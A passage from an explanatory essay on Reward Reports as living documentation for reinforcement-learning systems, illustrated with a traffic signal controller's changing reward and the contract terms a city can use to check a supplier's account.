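A single check also goes out of date when the supplier retrains the policy or the traffic changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating for as long as the system runs. It describes what the system optimizes, why the designers chose that objective over the alternatives, and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Gilbert and colleagues contrast these reports with impact assessments done before a purchase and with audits that compare a system with a fixed standard. Their examples include a chatbot, a game-playing program and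 Flow, the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues used.

The first version of a signal controller's report might state that the reward is minus vehicle delay, and that the designers expect no more than 5% of pedestrians to wait over a minute because the walk signal comes on every cycle without a button press. Suppose the event log shows after three months that 12% wait that long. The designers would record that their assumption was wrong, add pedestrians to the reward and set a date to check again. A councilor reading the report two years later could see why the reward changed and whether the change worked.

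This would be most useful for effects that build up slowly. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation software sent drivers along a shortcut that couldn't handle them all. An assessment before launch or a short trial could easily miss such an effect.

The main weakness is that the designers write the report themselves. A supplier could describe its objective in flattering terms or stop updating the report after signing the contract. A city can guard against this by writing requirements into the contract, such as disclosure of the reward formula, notice of every retraining and access to the raw event logs. City engineers or a university could then check the supplier's account against what happened at the junction.
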